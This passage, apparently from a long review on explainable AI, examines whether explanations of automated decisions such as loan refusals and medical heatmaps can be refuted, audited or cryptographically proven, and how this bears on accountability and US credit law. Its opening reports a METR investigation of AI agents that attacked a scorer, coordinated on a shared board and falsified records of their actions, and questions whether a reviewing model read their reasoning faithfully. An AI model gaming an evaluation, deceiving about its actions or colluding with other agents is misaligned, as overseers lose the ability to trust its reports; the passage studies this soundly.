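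Other evidence is mixed. Activity fell after the search found nothing useful about the scorer, but many agents also stopped running around then, for reasons METR does not know. One of the main coordinators wrote that it might retrieve earlier agents' hidden logs for its "exact task", which sounds more like a search for a solution.

The inference also depends on whether the agents were honest in their chains of thought and whether Sol read them correctly. METR searched for agents that planned to manipulate their own reasoning text and found no evidence of this, and the agents did not seem to expect the scorer to read it. They had less reason to disguise their motives there than in the record of their actions, which at least 96 transcripts show them falsifying in small experiments. Sol's accuracy is more doubtful, because it was one of the two models involved in the attack and METR found that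 it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators did not have time to check its labels for the 100 agents carefully.

The records could have shown that METR's conclusion was wrong. It would have counted against the conclusion if agents had kept looking for solutions after learning how the scorer worked, if they had dropped out as soon as they found a solution to their own task, or if agents that thought their task was solvable had joined at a much higher rate than the others. Joining rates would be hard to compare, because over 90% of the 533 agents already active on their shared message board joined quickly, leaving few that stayed out.

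An experiment would be a stronger test. Researchers could repeat the exercise in a sealed environment and tell half of the agents the truth, that the scorer checks only the code. If METR is right, most of those agents should submit the code without attacking anyone. If they attacked as often as the others, the goal of getting past the scorer could not be the main cause of the attacks.

METR could not run this experiment on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and closed it to researchers. Outsiders cannot repeat the labelling either, because OpenAI limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought. METR's explanation is falsifiable, but for now only OpenAI can arrange the test that could best refute it.

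## Can the recipient tell that an explanation is wrong?

An explanation can be refutable in principle even when the person who receives it has no way to refute it. Anyone who can run the bank's model can check the sentence "With $5,000 more income and all else equal, we would have approved you" in a few seconds, but the applicant can't run it. If she earned another $5,000 and applied again, her record would be months older and the bank might have retrained the model, so a second refusal wouldn't prove the sentence false.

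What people can refute depends on what they can see and what they can run:

| Party | What they can see | What they can run |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Her own record, the decision and the letter | Nothing, unless she applies again |
| Doctor using a diagnostic model | Each patient's scan, the prediction and the heatmap, and sometimes the confirmed diagnosis | Usually only scans of real patients |
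| Auditor with query access | The decision and the explanation for any application he makes up | The model and the explainer, without seeing inside them |
| Auditor with the weights | The same, plus the model's internals and perhaps its code and training data | Any test, including tests on altered copies |
| Provider | The same, plus any explanations it considered and didn't send | Any test, unless a vendor keeps the model |

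A loan applicant can only catch mistakes about herself, such as a late payment she never made. A doctor who sees many heatmap explanations may notice that they keep highlighting the edge of the scan, but he can't tell whether the heatmaps are wrong or the model really relies on the edge. An auditor with query access can find out by covering the edge and running the model again. The auditor would usually need the model's weights to check a claim about its internal steps.

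### What a single letter can hide

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote service to a bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour but gives another reason, such as their white shoes. They assume that the explanation must be true of the person and fit the decision, so the bouncer can't cite white shoes to someone wearing black ones. The explanation also implies that he refuses everyone in white shoes, but the person at the door can't check this because she sees only her own case.

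An applicant also can't tell from a single letter whether the bank's model secretly uses her sex, because a bank whose model ignores sex could have refused her and sent the same letter. Of all the possible yes-or-no rules that use only the permitted entries, exactly half refuse her, since each rule that approves her has an opposite that refuses her.

This proves only that a provider could hide a lie. For evidence from practice, Le Merrer and Trédan cite a study by Andreou and colleagues that found Facebook's explanations of why users saw particular adverts were incomplete and sometimes misleading.

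### What several applicants could find out together

If the bouncer lets in someone else wearing white shoes, his reason was false. Le Merrer and Trédan define an incoherent pair as two people who match on every feature that the provider may legitimately use but get different decisions. A model has at least one such pair if its decisions depend on sex, and none if it ignores sex. Finding a pair therefore proves that the model uses a feature it shouldn't, as long as the bank didn't change the model between the two decisions. Proving that no pair exists requires trying every possible input.

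Applicants would find this harder than people outside a club. The bank's letter gives only the principal reasons, so it doesn't imply that everyone with late payments is refused. Two applicants would have to match on all the permitted entries, and they may not know what those are.

Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how rare incoherent pairs are, using 30 small neural networks trained on German loan data. They treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner as the features a bank would want to hide. They took 50 real profiles and gave each one the four features of every other profile in turn. The decision changed in 4.25% of cases, and in 0.27% when they swapped only sex and marital status.

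They say a user would have to test 160 pairs, or 2,555 for sex and marital status alone, to be 99% confident of finding any discrimination of this kind. Based on their percentages, those numbers correspond to 99.9% confidence, and about 107 and 1,700 pairs would be enough for 99%. That is still far more than one applicant could collect, and a provider can limit the number of queries or ban people who send too many.

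A group could detect a wrong explanation more easily than one person could. Researchers studied Uber's surge pricing by running 43 accounts that acted as customers, and Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users could similarly pool their decisions and explanations. Discrimination would also be easier to find if it affected more decisions. But even if it affected only 0.27% of them, a bank with a million applicants would make about 2,700 decisions that could have gone the other way.

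### Choosing among defensible explanations

A bank can mislead an applicant without lying. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative contexts, in which everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones. A developer debugging her own model is in a cooperative context. A bank explaining a refusal is in an adversarial one, because the applicant might use the explanation to contest the decision. The bank would rather send an explanation that gives her nothing to contest, and it has several ways to get one:

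- **Choosing the explainer.** For one person's predicted income, SHAP gave a lot of credit to the first feature, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most to the ninth.
- **Choosing the settings.** Counterfactual methods depend on how the provider measures the size of a change, and even one method can return many answers. With a common type of model, each person in the German loan data had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
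- **Choosing the model.** On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions. SHAP still explained them differently for a person about whom they agreed.
- **Choosing the reference data.** In an artificial example with two groups of people, comparing someone with everybody instead of with her own group moved almost all the credit from one feature to another.

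If someone challenges the result, the bank may also be able to choose a favourable test, since Shanklin and colleagues showed that measures of faithfulness can conflict.

A precise claim like the $5,000 sentence is either true or false of the bank's model, whatever other explanations exist. Bordt and colleagues therefore go too far, at least for precise claims, when they conclude that explanations of black-box models are to some degree incontestable because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. But their examples show how much a provider can leave out while saying only true things. If 100 different changes would each have got the applicant approved, and some involve her postcode, the bank can send her a letter naming one that doesn't. Even an auditor with the weights couldn't refute that letter, because nothing in it is false. To show what it left out, he would have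 to search the model for other changes himself.

### Explainers that conceal a protected attribute

A provider can also build a system so that its explanations hide what the model uses. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found such manipulation feasible in realistic settings. One method exploits explainers such as LIME, which run the model on artificial applications unlike those of real people. Bordt and colleagues point out that a provider can change how its model treats artificial applications without changing its decisions about real ones. The explanation may then leave out a protected attribute, such as race, that influenced those decisions.

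People with relevant training may not notice that an explanation is wrong. According to *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), Lakkaraju and Bastani showed 47 law students explanations that made an unfair model for bail decisions look fair, and the students came to trust the model more.

### Audits with wider access

An auditor who can query the model can test the bank's explanation on as many applications as he likes, but Bordt and colleagues argue that he should test the model directly instead. If he wants to know whether the bank discriminates, he can run the model on applications he chooses and compare the approval rates for men and women. The bank's explanations add nothing to this, and the bank had a reason to make them uninformative.

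This is good advice for judging the model, but the applicant needs to know whether her letter is true. For that, the auditor has to test the explanation, even if the model is fair.

With the source code and training data, he could also check that the bank ran its explainer properly and with sensible settings, and find some kinds of deliberate manipulation. Bordt and colleagues note that he would still struggle to object to the bank's choice of model, because many models may be about equally accurate. An audit also covers only the model the auditor saw, and Yadav and colleagues warn that a provider could change the model afterwards, or use one model for decisions and another for explanations. Any audit also requires access, which depends partly on the law.

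### Proof that the bank ran the explainer it promised

Cryptography can give the applicant some assurance without giving her the model. Le Merrer and Trédan suggested researching this, and Yadav and colleagues built a two-stage system of this kind, ExpProof, for the explainer LIME.

First, the bank publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The bank can't later find a different set of weights that matches the same string. It can commit to LIME's settings in the same way, or publish them.

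Then, with each decision, the bank sends the applicant the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which her software can use to check that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights. LIME needs random artificial applications, and a dishonest bank might pick ones that suit it. To prevent this, the bank commits to one random number in advance and the applicant's software supplies another. The two numbers together determine the artificial applications, so neither side can choose them.

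Such proofs used to be very slow. Yadav and colleagues reduced the computation by having the proof confirm that LIME's answer is the best fit instead of finding the best fit again. In their tests with neural networks and standard LIME, a proof took at most a minute and a half to make and 0.12 seconds to check. That would be practical for loan decisions, though the tests used three standard datasets rather than a bank's own system.

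With a proof like this, even one applicant can be confident that the bank explained the same model it committed to. Applicants with the same commitment can also compare the decisions they received. If two decisions are inconsistent, the bank can't dismiss the inconsistency by saying that it updated the model in between.

But the proof leaves several things open:

- **Whether LIME is right about the model.** Yadav and colleagues call an explanation correct if the bank followed the algorithm. If LIME misrepresents the model, the proof certifies that the bank computed the misrepresentation properly.
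- **Whether the bank chose fairly.** The bank picks the model and may pick the settings before it commits to them. If it built the model to mislead LIME, it could commit to that model and attach a valid proof to every misleading explanation.
- **Whether the record is accurate.** If the credit bureau invented a late payment, the proof is still valid.
- **Whether the model decided the case.** A loan officer may have overruled it, or a separate rule may have caused the refusal.

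An explanation can also be correctly computed but uninformative. If the applicant is far from the cutoff, LIME may test only applications that the bank would refuse, so it can't show what separates refusals from approvals. Yadav and colleagues therefore include a version of LIME that first looks for the nearest application with a different decision and explains the model's behaviour there.

### What incorrect explanations do to people

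Most recipients have neither an auditor nor a proof, so they have to judge an explanation by reading it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reviews three experiments in which researchers deliberately gave people wrong explanations. Morrison and colleagues found that people, especially non-experts, classified birds less accurately when given wrong explanations. Spitzer and colleagues found a similar effect for architectural styles, and their participants also did worse when they later worked alone. Cabitza and colleagues reported similar results for logic puzzles.

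These experiments compared right explanations with plainly wrong ones, in tasks where people could partly rely on their own judgement. Other researchers compared real explainers and found little connection between an explainer's correctness score and how well people did with its explanations. Nguyen and colleagues found none for image classification, where people often succeeded despite poor heatmaps. Colin and colleagues found no clear connection, and on some datasets people understood the model less well with the more correct explanations. The explainers also differed in other ways, such as how complicated their heatmaps looked, so these results can't isolate the effect of correctness.

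*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* varied only the correctness of the explanations. The researchers showed 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line contained either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), hidden among random bumps of about the same size. A heatmap highlighted the part of the line that supposedly decided the class. The AI was imaginary, so the researchers knew the correct explanation exactly. They made the heatmaps less correct by sliding the highlighted region sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the peak or valley.

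Each participant saw heatmaps of only one level of correctness. They first predicted the AI's answer for 20 lines and learned after each one whether they were right. Then they predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would get half right. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

| Correctness of the heatmaps | Participants | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who described the right pattern |
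|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People with 70% or 55% correct heatmaps did clearly worse than people with fully correct ones, and hardly better than guessing. People with 85% correct heatmaps also did worse than those with fully correct ones, but that difference might be due to chance. The 55% group did only slightly worse than the 70% group, and the researchers could rule out a difference of ten percentage points or more. They think there may be a threshold between 100% and 70% correctness, below which very few people learn the pattern.

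Even fully correct heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the right pattern, though a shape may be hard to put into words.

The closest evidence from the experiment is how well people thought they understood the AI, since it didn't ask whether they thought the heatmaps were wrong. Of the people shown fully correct heatmaps, 59% said they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% of those shown 70% correct heatmaps and 37% of those shown 55% correct ones. When the heatmaps were fully correct, people's ratings of the explanations were modestly related to how well they predicted. Otherwise, the two were mostly unrelated. So a recipient's feeling that she understands is least informative when the explanation is bad.

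It is unclear how far this applies to refused applicants. No group worked without heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether a 70% correct heatmap is worse than none. A letter in plain words may also be easier to use than a heatmap on an abstract line. But the participants had 20 chances to compare the explanation with the AI's actual answers, while an applicant gets only one letter.

### Why plausibility is a poor guide

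A recipient without access to the model will probably ask whether the explanation makes sense. Researchers often do the same. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites a review in which 68 of 181 papers that tested a new explainer quantitatively used plausibility as a criterion.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* uses a causal diagram to argue that, once the explanation is fixed, its plausibility gives no further information about whether it is faithful.

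A plausible explanation is somewhat more likely to be true if the model and the person reading it learned from the same facts. Lenders distrust late payments because of past defaults, and a bank trains its model on past defaults too, so a letter that blames late payments is somewhat more likely to be true than one that blames the hour of the application. But the bank also knows which explanations sound plausible. If it picks the most plausible one from many candidates, the applicant can infer very little from how plausible it sounds.

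An implausible explanation can also be useful. Suppose a model recognises a bee in a photograph, and the explanation highlights the flowers and labels them "flower". Nobody would identify a bee that way, but the explanation clearly shows what the model did and reveals a fault. Researchers who selected explainers for plausibility would tend to reject the one that exposed this fault.

The paper calls an explanation misleading if it is plausible but the prediction it supports is wrong, even if it describes the model accurately. In an earlier study by the same researchers, on two kinds of medical scan, heatmaps were no more plausible for correct predictions than for incorrect ones.

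If sensible-looking heatmaps are equally common for right and wrong answers, a doctor can't use them to decide when to trust a model. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, the doctor is right 80% of the time on whatever cases he decides himself, and he accepts the model's answer in the 70% of cases where the heatmap looks sensible. Together they will be right in 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87% of cases. This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it can't exceed the higher one. To do better than the model alone, he has to accept its right answers more often than its wrong ones. If he accepted 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, they would be right in about 94% of cases.

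*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* also includes data from 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours with help from a model and its heatmaps. They rated each heatmap from 0 to 10 on how well it matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when their final grade agreed with the model's and 3.82 when it didn't.

The paper concludes that plausible heatmaps made the surgeons more likely to accept the model's answer. That may be true, but a surgeon who already agreed with the model would probably rate its heatmap more highly. The researchers adjusted for how easy each case was, which doesn't rule this out.

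They also compared 16 explainers on brain scans and found that those that produced more plausible heatmaps also produced more misleading ones. This is almost inevitable, because the model's errors were the same for every explainer, and an explainer that makes everything look more plausible also makes the errors look more plausible. But a hospital that chose the most convincing explainer would get more convincing support for wrong diagnoses.

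The paper suggests telling users how often misleading explanations occur, and showing them the model's second most likely answer with its own explanation. The doctor can then compare the two explanations without access to the model. If the heatmaps for "high grade" and "low grade" highlight the same part of the scan, he knows they can't explain why the model chose one grade over the other.

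## How does an irrefutable explanation keep responsibility from being assigned?

Suppose the refused applicant complains to a regulator that the bank's letter is false. If the bank wrote only that her late payments were "important", the regulator may have no way to decide whether she is right. Longo and colleagues concluded from this kind of problem that it is hard to hold practitioners accountable for the accuracy of their explanations. They needed only a few sentences to say so, but the argument has several steps:

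1. A provider is accountable for an explanation only if a forum, such as a court or a regulator, can judge it.
2. To judge whether the explanation is true, the forum needs a standard of error, meaning some result that would count as showing it false.
3. For an irrefutable explanation, there is no such result.
4. The provider has therefore committed itself to nothing, and no forum can find that it gave a false account.
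5. Nobody answers for the explanation, and someone who did nothing wrong may get the blame for the decision.

### How strong is the argument?

The requirement that a forum can pass judgement comes from Bovens. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a more detailed description by Olsen (2015), in which accountability involves establishing the facts and who was responsible, applying standards to "conduct and reasons given", and being able to punish misconduct.

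The argument has a gap because a regulator can judge the bank's conduct separately from its reasons. Even if the regulator can't show that the reasons are false, it can fault the bank for giving reasons that nobody could check, much as a teacher can fail a student who answers "various factors". But it can charge the bank with failing to explain only if the rules require specific reasons. If the rules penalize false reasons and allow vague ones, the bank's safest choice is to be vague.

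A forum may also have evidence besides tests on the model. Suppose the regulator finds an email in which the bank's own data scientist warned that half of the explainer's reasons were wrong. The email would be good evidence of carelessness, even though the letter is too vague to refute. But the data scientist had to give "important" a definite meaning to count the wrong reasons, so someone at the bank had a standard of error that the applicant never saw.

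The point about commitment is the most convincing. If a bank says it would have approved an applicant with $5,000 more income, but the model still rejects the application with that income, the bank's statement is false, whether somebody lied or the bank trusted bad software. Saying only that income was "important" doesn't commit the bank to any such result.

The last step may not happen. People may blame nobody, and a precise, true explanation can also lead people to blame the wrong party.

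### Blame for the decision and blame for the explanation

The bank can be at fault for its decision, its explanation, both or neither. If its model counted her sex against her and the bank admitted this in its letter, the letter would be true but the decision would be discriminatory. If the model was sound but the letter cited the wrong entries, the bank would owe her a new letter but not a loan. It is not especially rare for an AI to give wrong reasons for a right answer. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of news checking in which 25% of GPT-4's explanations gave incorrect reasons for correct labels.

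The two kinds of blame affect each other, because people use explanations to decide who was at fault. Martens and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose self-driving car has crashed. The manufacturer cites poor road conditions and human error but leaves out the car's delayed braking. Both reasons may be true, so testing them would not expose the omission. An investigator would have to get the manufacturer to make a further claim, for example that the brakes responded on time, which the car's data could refute.

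People sometimes notice when an explanation shifts blame. Afroogh and colleagues describe research on chatbots that apologised for biased answers. When the apology explained where the bias came from, participants thought the chatbot was deflecting blame onto things like its training data. A company can likewise correctly explain what caused an error without accepting responsibility for it.

### Tracing a false reason

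Suppose the bank's letter contains a testable claim: "Your late payments raised your estimated risk more than anything else in your record." An auditor from the regulator removes the late payments from a copy of her credit file, runs the file through the bank's whole system, and finds that the estimate barely changes. When he replaces her short credit history instead, the estimate falls a long way, which shows that the reason in the letter was false.

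Any of five parties might have caused this:

- **The credit bureau** may have reported late payments that she never made. But that would make the letter false about her, not about the model. Since the model hardly reacted to the late payments, a mistake by the bureau can't explain what the auditor found.
- **The modeller** may have mislabelled the data, so that the column called "late payments" really holds the length of her credit history.
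- **The explainer's vendor** may have sold software that gave late payments the highest score although the model barely used them.
- **The bank's staff** convert the explainer's scores into standard phrases called reason codes. They may have matched the top score to the wrong phrase.
- **The bank** may have explained a newer model than the one that refused her, or never tested the explainer at all.

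If the bank has kept the right data, the auditor can find the faulty step fairly quickly. He runs the saved model on the saved application to check that it gives the original estimate. Then he looks at the explainer's saved output. If it lists the applicant's credit history first, the staff made the mistake when they chose the reason code.

If the explainer ranked "late payments" first, a person checking the explanation can change the number in that column directly. If the estimate falls a lot, the explainer was right about the column but the label was wrong, so the modeller made the mistake. If the estimate hardly moves, the explainer seems to have misdescribed the model.

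The vendor could still object that its scores were never supposed to predict the effect of changing one entry. This objection might be fair, given the conflicting tests of faithfulness. To settle it, the auditor needs the faithfulness specification that the vendor and the bank agreed on.

Even an explainer that meets its specification will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the vendor promised that the top-ranked reason would pass the auditor's test for at least 95% of refused applicants, and the bank measured 97% before adopting the software. The vendor has kept its promise, but this applicant is among the 3% whose top-ranked reason fails the test. If the bank refuses 20,000 people a year, it sends about 600 letters that give a false reason. The record should also name the person at the bank who decided that this was acceptable.

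A full record would therefore contain the following:

| Record | What the auditor can find out | What someone can say if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, application and explainer output | Which step went wrong | "We have updated the model since then." |
| The exact claim | What the bank said was true | "That isn't what we meant by important." |
| Specification | Which test the explainer had to pass | "You ran the wrong test." |
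| Tolerance | How many false reasons the bank accepted | "Every explanation is approximate." |
| Test result | Whether anyone checked the explainer before using it | "Nobody could have known." |
| Named signatory | Who accepted the remaining errors | "Somebody else approved it." |

Suppose the staff did choose the wrong reason code, but the bank kept no records that would show it. The applicant complains to the credit bureau, which confirms that the late payments are real, and she gives up. If she goes to the regulator instead, the bank blames the vendor's software, and the vendor replies that it only supplies scores. The staff have since replaced the list of codes. The bank might even cancel the vendor's contract and buy another explainer. That would punish a company that did nothing wrong, and if the new list has the same mistake, the bank will keep sending false letters.

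### Many hands

It is hard to assign responsibility for an outcome that many people helped to cause. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" in a 1996 paper, but the phrase is older. Bovens's working paper, *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability*, cites a 1980 article by Dennis Thompson about the same problem among public officials.

Nissenbaum described three other barriers to accountability for computer systems. Developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer, and companies own software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-authored, reconsiders all four barriers for machine learning. It combines her analysis of moral blame with more recent work that, like Bovens's, treats accountability as a relationship.

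Explainers can strengthen each barrier to assigning responsibility. A bank that adds an explainer to its model also adds a vendor and staff who handle the scores, so more people could have caused a letter that gives a false reason. The vendor can excuse an error by saying that every explanation is approximate, just as developers say that all software has bugs. A declared error tolerance limits that excuse, and a named signatory makes it harder for the bank to blame the software. Records do little about ownership without liability, because a vendor's contract may exclude liability for false reasons even when an auditor can clearly prove they are false.

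Even with good records, the forum still has to decide how much each party should answer for. The auditor might establish, for example, that the vendor warned against using its explainer on entries that usually occur together, that the bank ignored the warning, and that a member of staff noticed odd reasons but kept quiet.

A forum can deal with missing records without finding out what happened. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* mentions two existing legal responses. A court can draw inferences against a party that could have supplied the information, or impose liability for unreasonable record-keeping. If the bank had deleted its model, a regulator could presume that the letter was false. This is an exception to the argument from refutability, because the regulator would hold the bank to account for an explanation that nobody had refuted. The presumption also gives banks a good reason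 to keep their records.

The paper adds that such records have to be planned. A doctor who didn't write down her reasons for a diagnosis can still try to give them when a patient sues, but an AI system stores information about its decisions only if its designers build it to.

### What do practitioners check?

The test result is probably the record most often missing. Moshkovitz and colleagues note complaints in earlier studies that researchers often rely on anecdotes or assumptions instead of tests that an explanation could fail.

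Moshkovitz and colleagues also want researchers to test explanations with people in the setting where the explanations will be used. They concede that perhaps no single paper meets every point on their checklist, but earlier papers have met each point separately.

Hoffman's review, summarised by Afroogh and colleagues, looked at what explanation systems offered their users. Hoffman started with 165 articles and kept 34 systems from 2019–2021 that met strict criteria, which included producing actual explanations by machine. Most gave users only low-level support, such as pointing out surface features of the input. The most helpful kind of explanation, in which the user and the system adapt to each other, was the least used. The review covers what the systems provided, so it can't show whether their explanations were true.

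Professionals also trust explanations that they have misread. Afroogh and colleagues cite work by Kaur and others on SHAP and InterpretML, a toolkit for building and inspecting models, in which even trained people misinterpreted the charts and trusted the tools too much. According to *Why do explanations fail?*, both users and machine-learning practitioners often overlook faithfulness. This can affect which systems people use, because developers who find an explanation useful become more confident about releasing the model, whether or not they understood the explanation correctly.

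In a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased model that came with explanations. The explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. The figure doesn't measure the harm done by the explanations, because the biased model might have reduced accuracy just as much without them. But the study gives reason to doubt that professionals will notice a faulty model by reading its explanations.

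None of this is direct evidence about banks. A bank might test its explainer more carefully than researchers usually do in their papers, or rely on its vendor and not test it at all. Martens and colleagues want researchers to measure how often faulty explanations occur and how much harm they cause, which suggests good figures are still lacking.

### Assigning responsibility without an explanation

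A forum can sometimes hold a company responsible without asking for an explanation. Under strict liability, someone who causes an injury has to pay for it even if they weren't careless. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* gives the example of American product liability, where a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without the court asking how the manufacturer arrived at the design. The manufacturer bears the cost because it has the money and expertise to test its products, and consumers don't.

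This reasoning fits the bank's letter well, since the bank can test its explainer and the applicant can't. If the bank were strictly liable for false letters, the regulator wouldn't have to work out which of the five parties had caused the mistake. The bank would compensate the applicant and could then try to recover the money from its vendor. But someone would still have to show that the letter was false, which is possible only if the explanation can be refuted.

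An irrefutable explanation need not keep responsibility from being assigned if the company is liable for the outcome. When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, the injury is obvious, and the victim can claim compensation without an explanation of the car's software. But when a lender refuses a loan, it is hard to tell whether the applicant was wronged, because nobody can know whether she would have repaid.

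Testing the outcomes of many decisions avoids part of this difficulty, and some discrimination can be detected only this way. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply with comparable records, and the bank refuses 200 of the men and 300 of the women. A regulator could conclude from these figures that the bank probably discriminates and order it to change its model. The regulator would not need to read the bank's letters, so writing vaguer ones would not protect the bank.

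But the figures don't show which 100 or so of the 300 women would have got a loan if the bank had treated women like men. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* accepts that statistical evidence can't establish blame or innocence for a particular decision. The regulator could make the bank pay each of the 300 women a third of her loss, which would be roughly fair. The applicant still wouldn't know what to correct in her record.

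Afroogh and colleagues go further and want to replace explanations of black-box models with verification. Experts would test a system's outputs and certify its performance, and users would rely on the certificate. They compare this to acetaminophen, a painkiller that doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. They fear that explanations create a "false sense of accountability" and discourage people from developing proper checks.

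They also argue that explainers make faults harder to find. When experts disagreed with a heatmap that had passed its test, the model might have used the wrong features, the explainer might have misrepresented the model, or the test might have been incomplete. The fault-finding case partly supports this. Two of the five suspects, the vendor and the staff who chose the reason codes, were involved only because the bank had to explain its decision. The auditor could still tell the suspects apart, only because the claim was precise and the bank had kept everything he needed.

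Certification may well be the better safeguard for a system that gives medical advice or lands aircraft, because experts can see how the cases turn out. It suits refused loans less well, because a certificate that a model predicts default accurately does not show that the bank treated a particular applicant correctly. A claim about performance also needs a specification and a tolerance, just as an explanation does. Without them, the certifiers have not committed themselves to anything.

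### Does weak accountability make decisions worse?

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues that people who care only about outcomes should still want explanations for many current AI systems. He is replying to some philosophers who argue that an accurate system needs no explanation, because what matters is that it leads to good outcomes. One of his reasons is that an AI system usually works with a human decision-maker, and a more accurate system doesn't always lead to better decisions.

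For example, he cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters given a system with 85% accuracy did worse than those given one with 75% accuracy. They also spent less time on the task, apparently because they trusted the system and stopped checking.

Buijsman also argues that after a mistake, somebody has to find out why it happened and who should fix it, and the person affected needs to know the reasoning in order to challenge it. If the human relied on the system and nobody knows why the system failed, the same mistake is likely to happen again. A slightly less accurate system whose mistakes people can correct might therefore do better over several years. In the loan example, the regulator could order a correction to the reason codes only after finding out that they were the problem.

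This argument is plausible, but Buijsman supports it with reasoning and doesn't measure how accountability affects error rates. He also admits that expecting explanations to lead to precise repairs may be partly wishful thinking, since developers have few ways to fix a neural network apart from retraining it. And people can diagnose some mistakes from the outputs alone. For example, it was easy to guess why Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light.

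His evidence on explanations is mixed. Feature attributions and counterfactuals did little or nothing to improve how people relied on AI systems. In a few studies, people relied less on wrong answers and did better overall when explanations were designed to make the system's answer easier to check. But people in those studies could check only the answer, not whether the explanation described the model correctly. The results therefore support explanations that help people check answers, but they don't show that refutable explanations of a model improve decisions.

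Buijsman recommends giving AI a supporting role, so that a human makes the decision and can explain it without referring to the AI. At the bank, software might point out missing documents while a loan officer decides on grounds she can state. The applicant then has someone who answers for the decision. But *Accountability of AI Under the Law* notes that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards. The loan officer's explanation may also be harder to refute than a model's, because the auditor can't test it by rerunning the decision with one entry changed, as he can with a saved model.

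### When nobody can impose a penalty

Proving an explanation false changes little if the provider faces no consequences. Suppose the bank hires the auditor itself and his contract forbids him to publish. He reports the 600 false letters a year, and the bank files his report away. He has refuted every one of them, but the applicants never find out and the bank pays nothing. In Olsen's terms, he has established the facts, but nobody has the capability to punish the bank.

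Longo and colleagues see this as part of a wider imbalance of power between companies and the people their systems affect. They argue that explanations are not enough without a working way to contest decisions. They also want companies to justify their decisions, because a decision can follow logically from a model and still be unfair. If the bank truthfully told the applicant that it had refused her because of her postcode, she couldn't refute the explanation. She could object to the bank using postcodes, but she would need a forum with the power to stop it.

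Accountability requires more than liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and notes that Nissenbaum considered answerability a crucial part of responsibility. A bank that automatically paid $50 for every false letter would be liable, but it might never have to explain why the letters were false. If correcting the reason codes cost more than the payments, the bank might just keep paying.

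Martens and colleagues note that recipients currently have to assess the quality of explanations themselves. They support proposals to require developers of explainers to disclose risks and possible harms to regulators in advance. For the bank's explainer, that could mean giving the regulator the specification, the tolerance and the test results before the bank sends its first letter. The error rate could then be known before any applicant received a wrong explanation, but applicants would still depend on a regulator that reads the results and can act on them.

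## What does the law demand of an explanation, and who has been held to it?

A refused loan applicant in the United States has a right to accurate reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a creditor 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell her its decision. If it refuses her, it must either state its principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, also publishes an official interpretation. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".

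### What a US lender has to get right

The creditor's explanation must be faithful to how it made the decision, not merely plausible. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the creditor must say so, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The creditor may not leave out a principal reason, or name a factor that its scoring system never scored. If a loan officer made the decision, the reasons must come from what he reviewed. Shanklin and colleagues find further support for this requirement in the Act's history. Legislators expected creditors to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves, which would hardly work if a creditor could give a harmless reason instead of the real one.

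Lenders often tick their reasons on a standard form. An appendix to the regulation, as reproduced by the website CustomsMobile in August 2026, forbids them to tick the closest reason on the list if it isn't the one they used. For example, a lender that considers only bank references has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

Very vague letters also break the rule. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) quotes the part of the regulation that bars a creditor from citing only its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach the qualifying score. A letter that said only "We considered your overall profile" would presumably break the rule too.

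But a bank could probably satisfy the law with an explanation close to "Income was important." Under the official interpretation, a creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A creditor may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so a bank can presumably write "income" without saying whether it was too low or too irregular.

The bank also chooses its own method for selecting reasons. The official interpretation gives two examples and accepts any other method with substantially similar results. Both examples start from the points that the applicant received for each factor. The first compares them with the average points of people who only just passed, and the second with the average points of all applicants. Suppose a scorecard gives these figures:

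| Factor | The refused applicant | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 10 | 30 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 5 | 20 | 40 |

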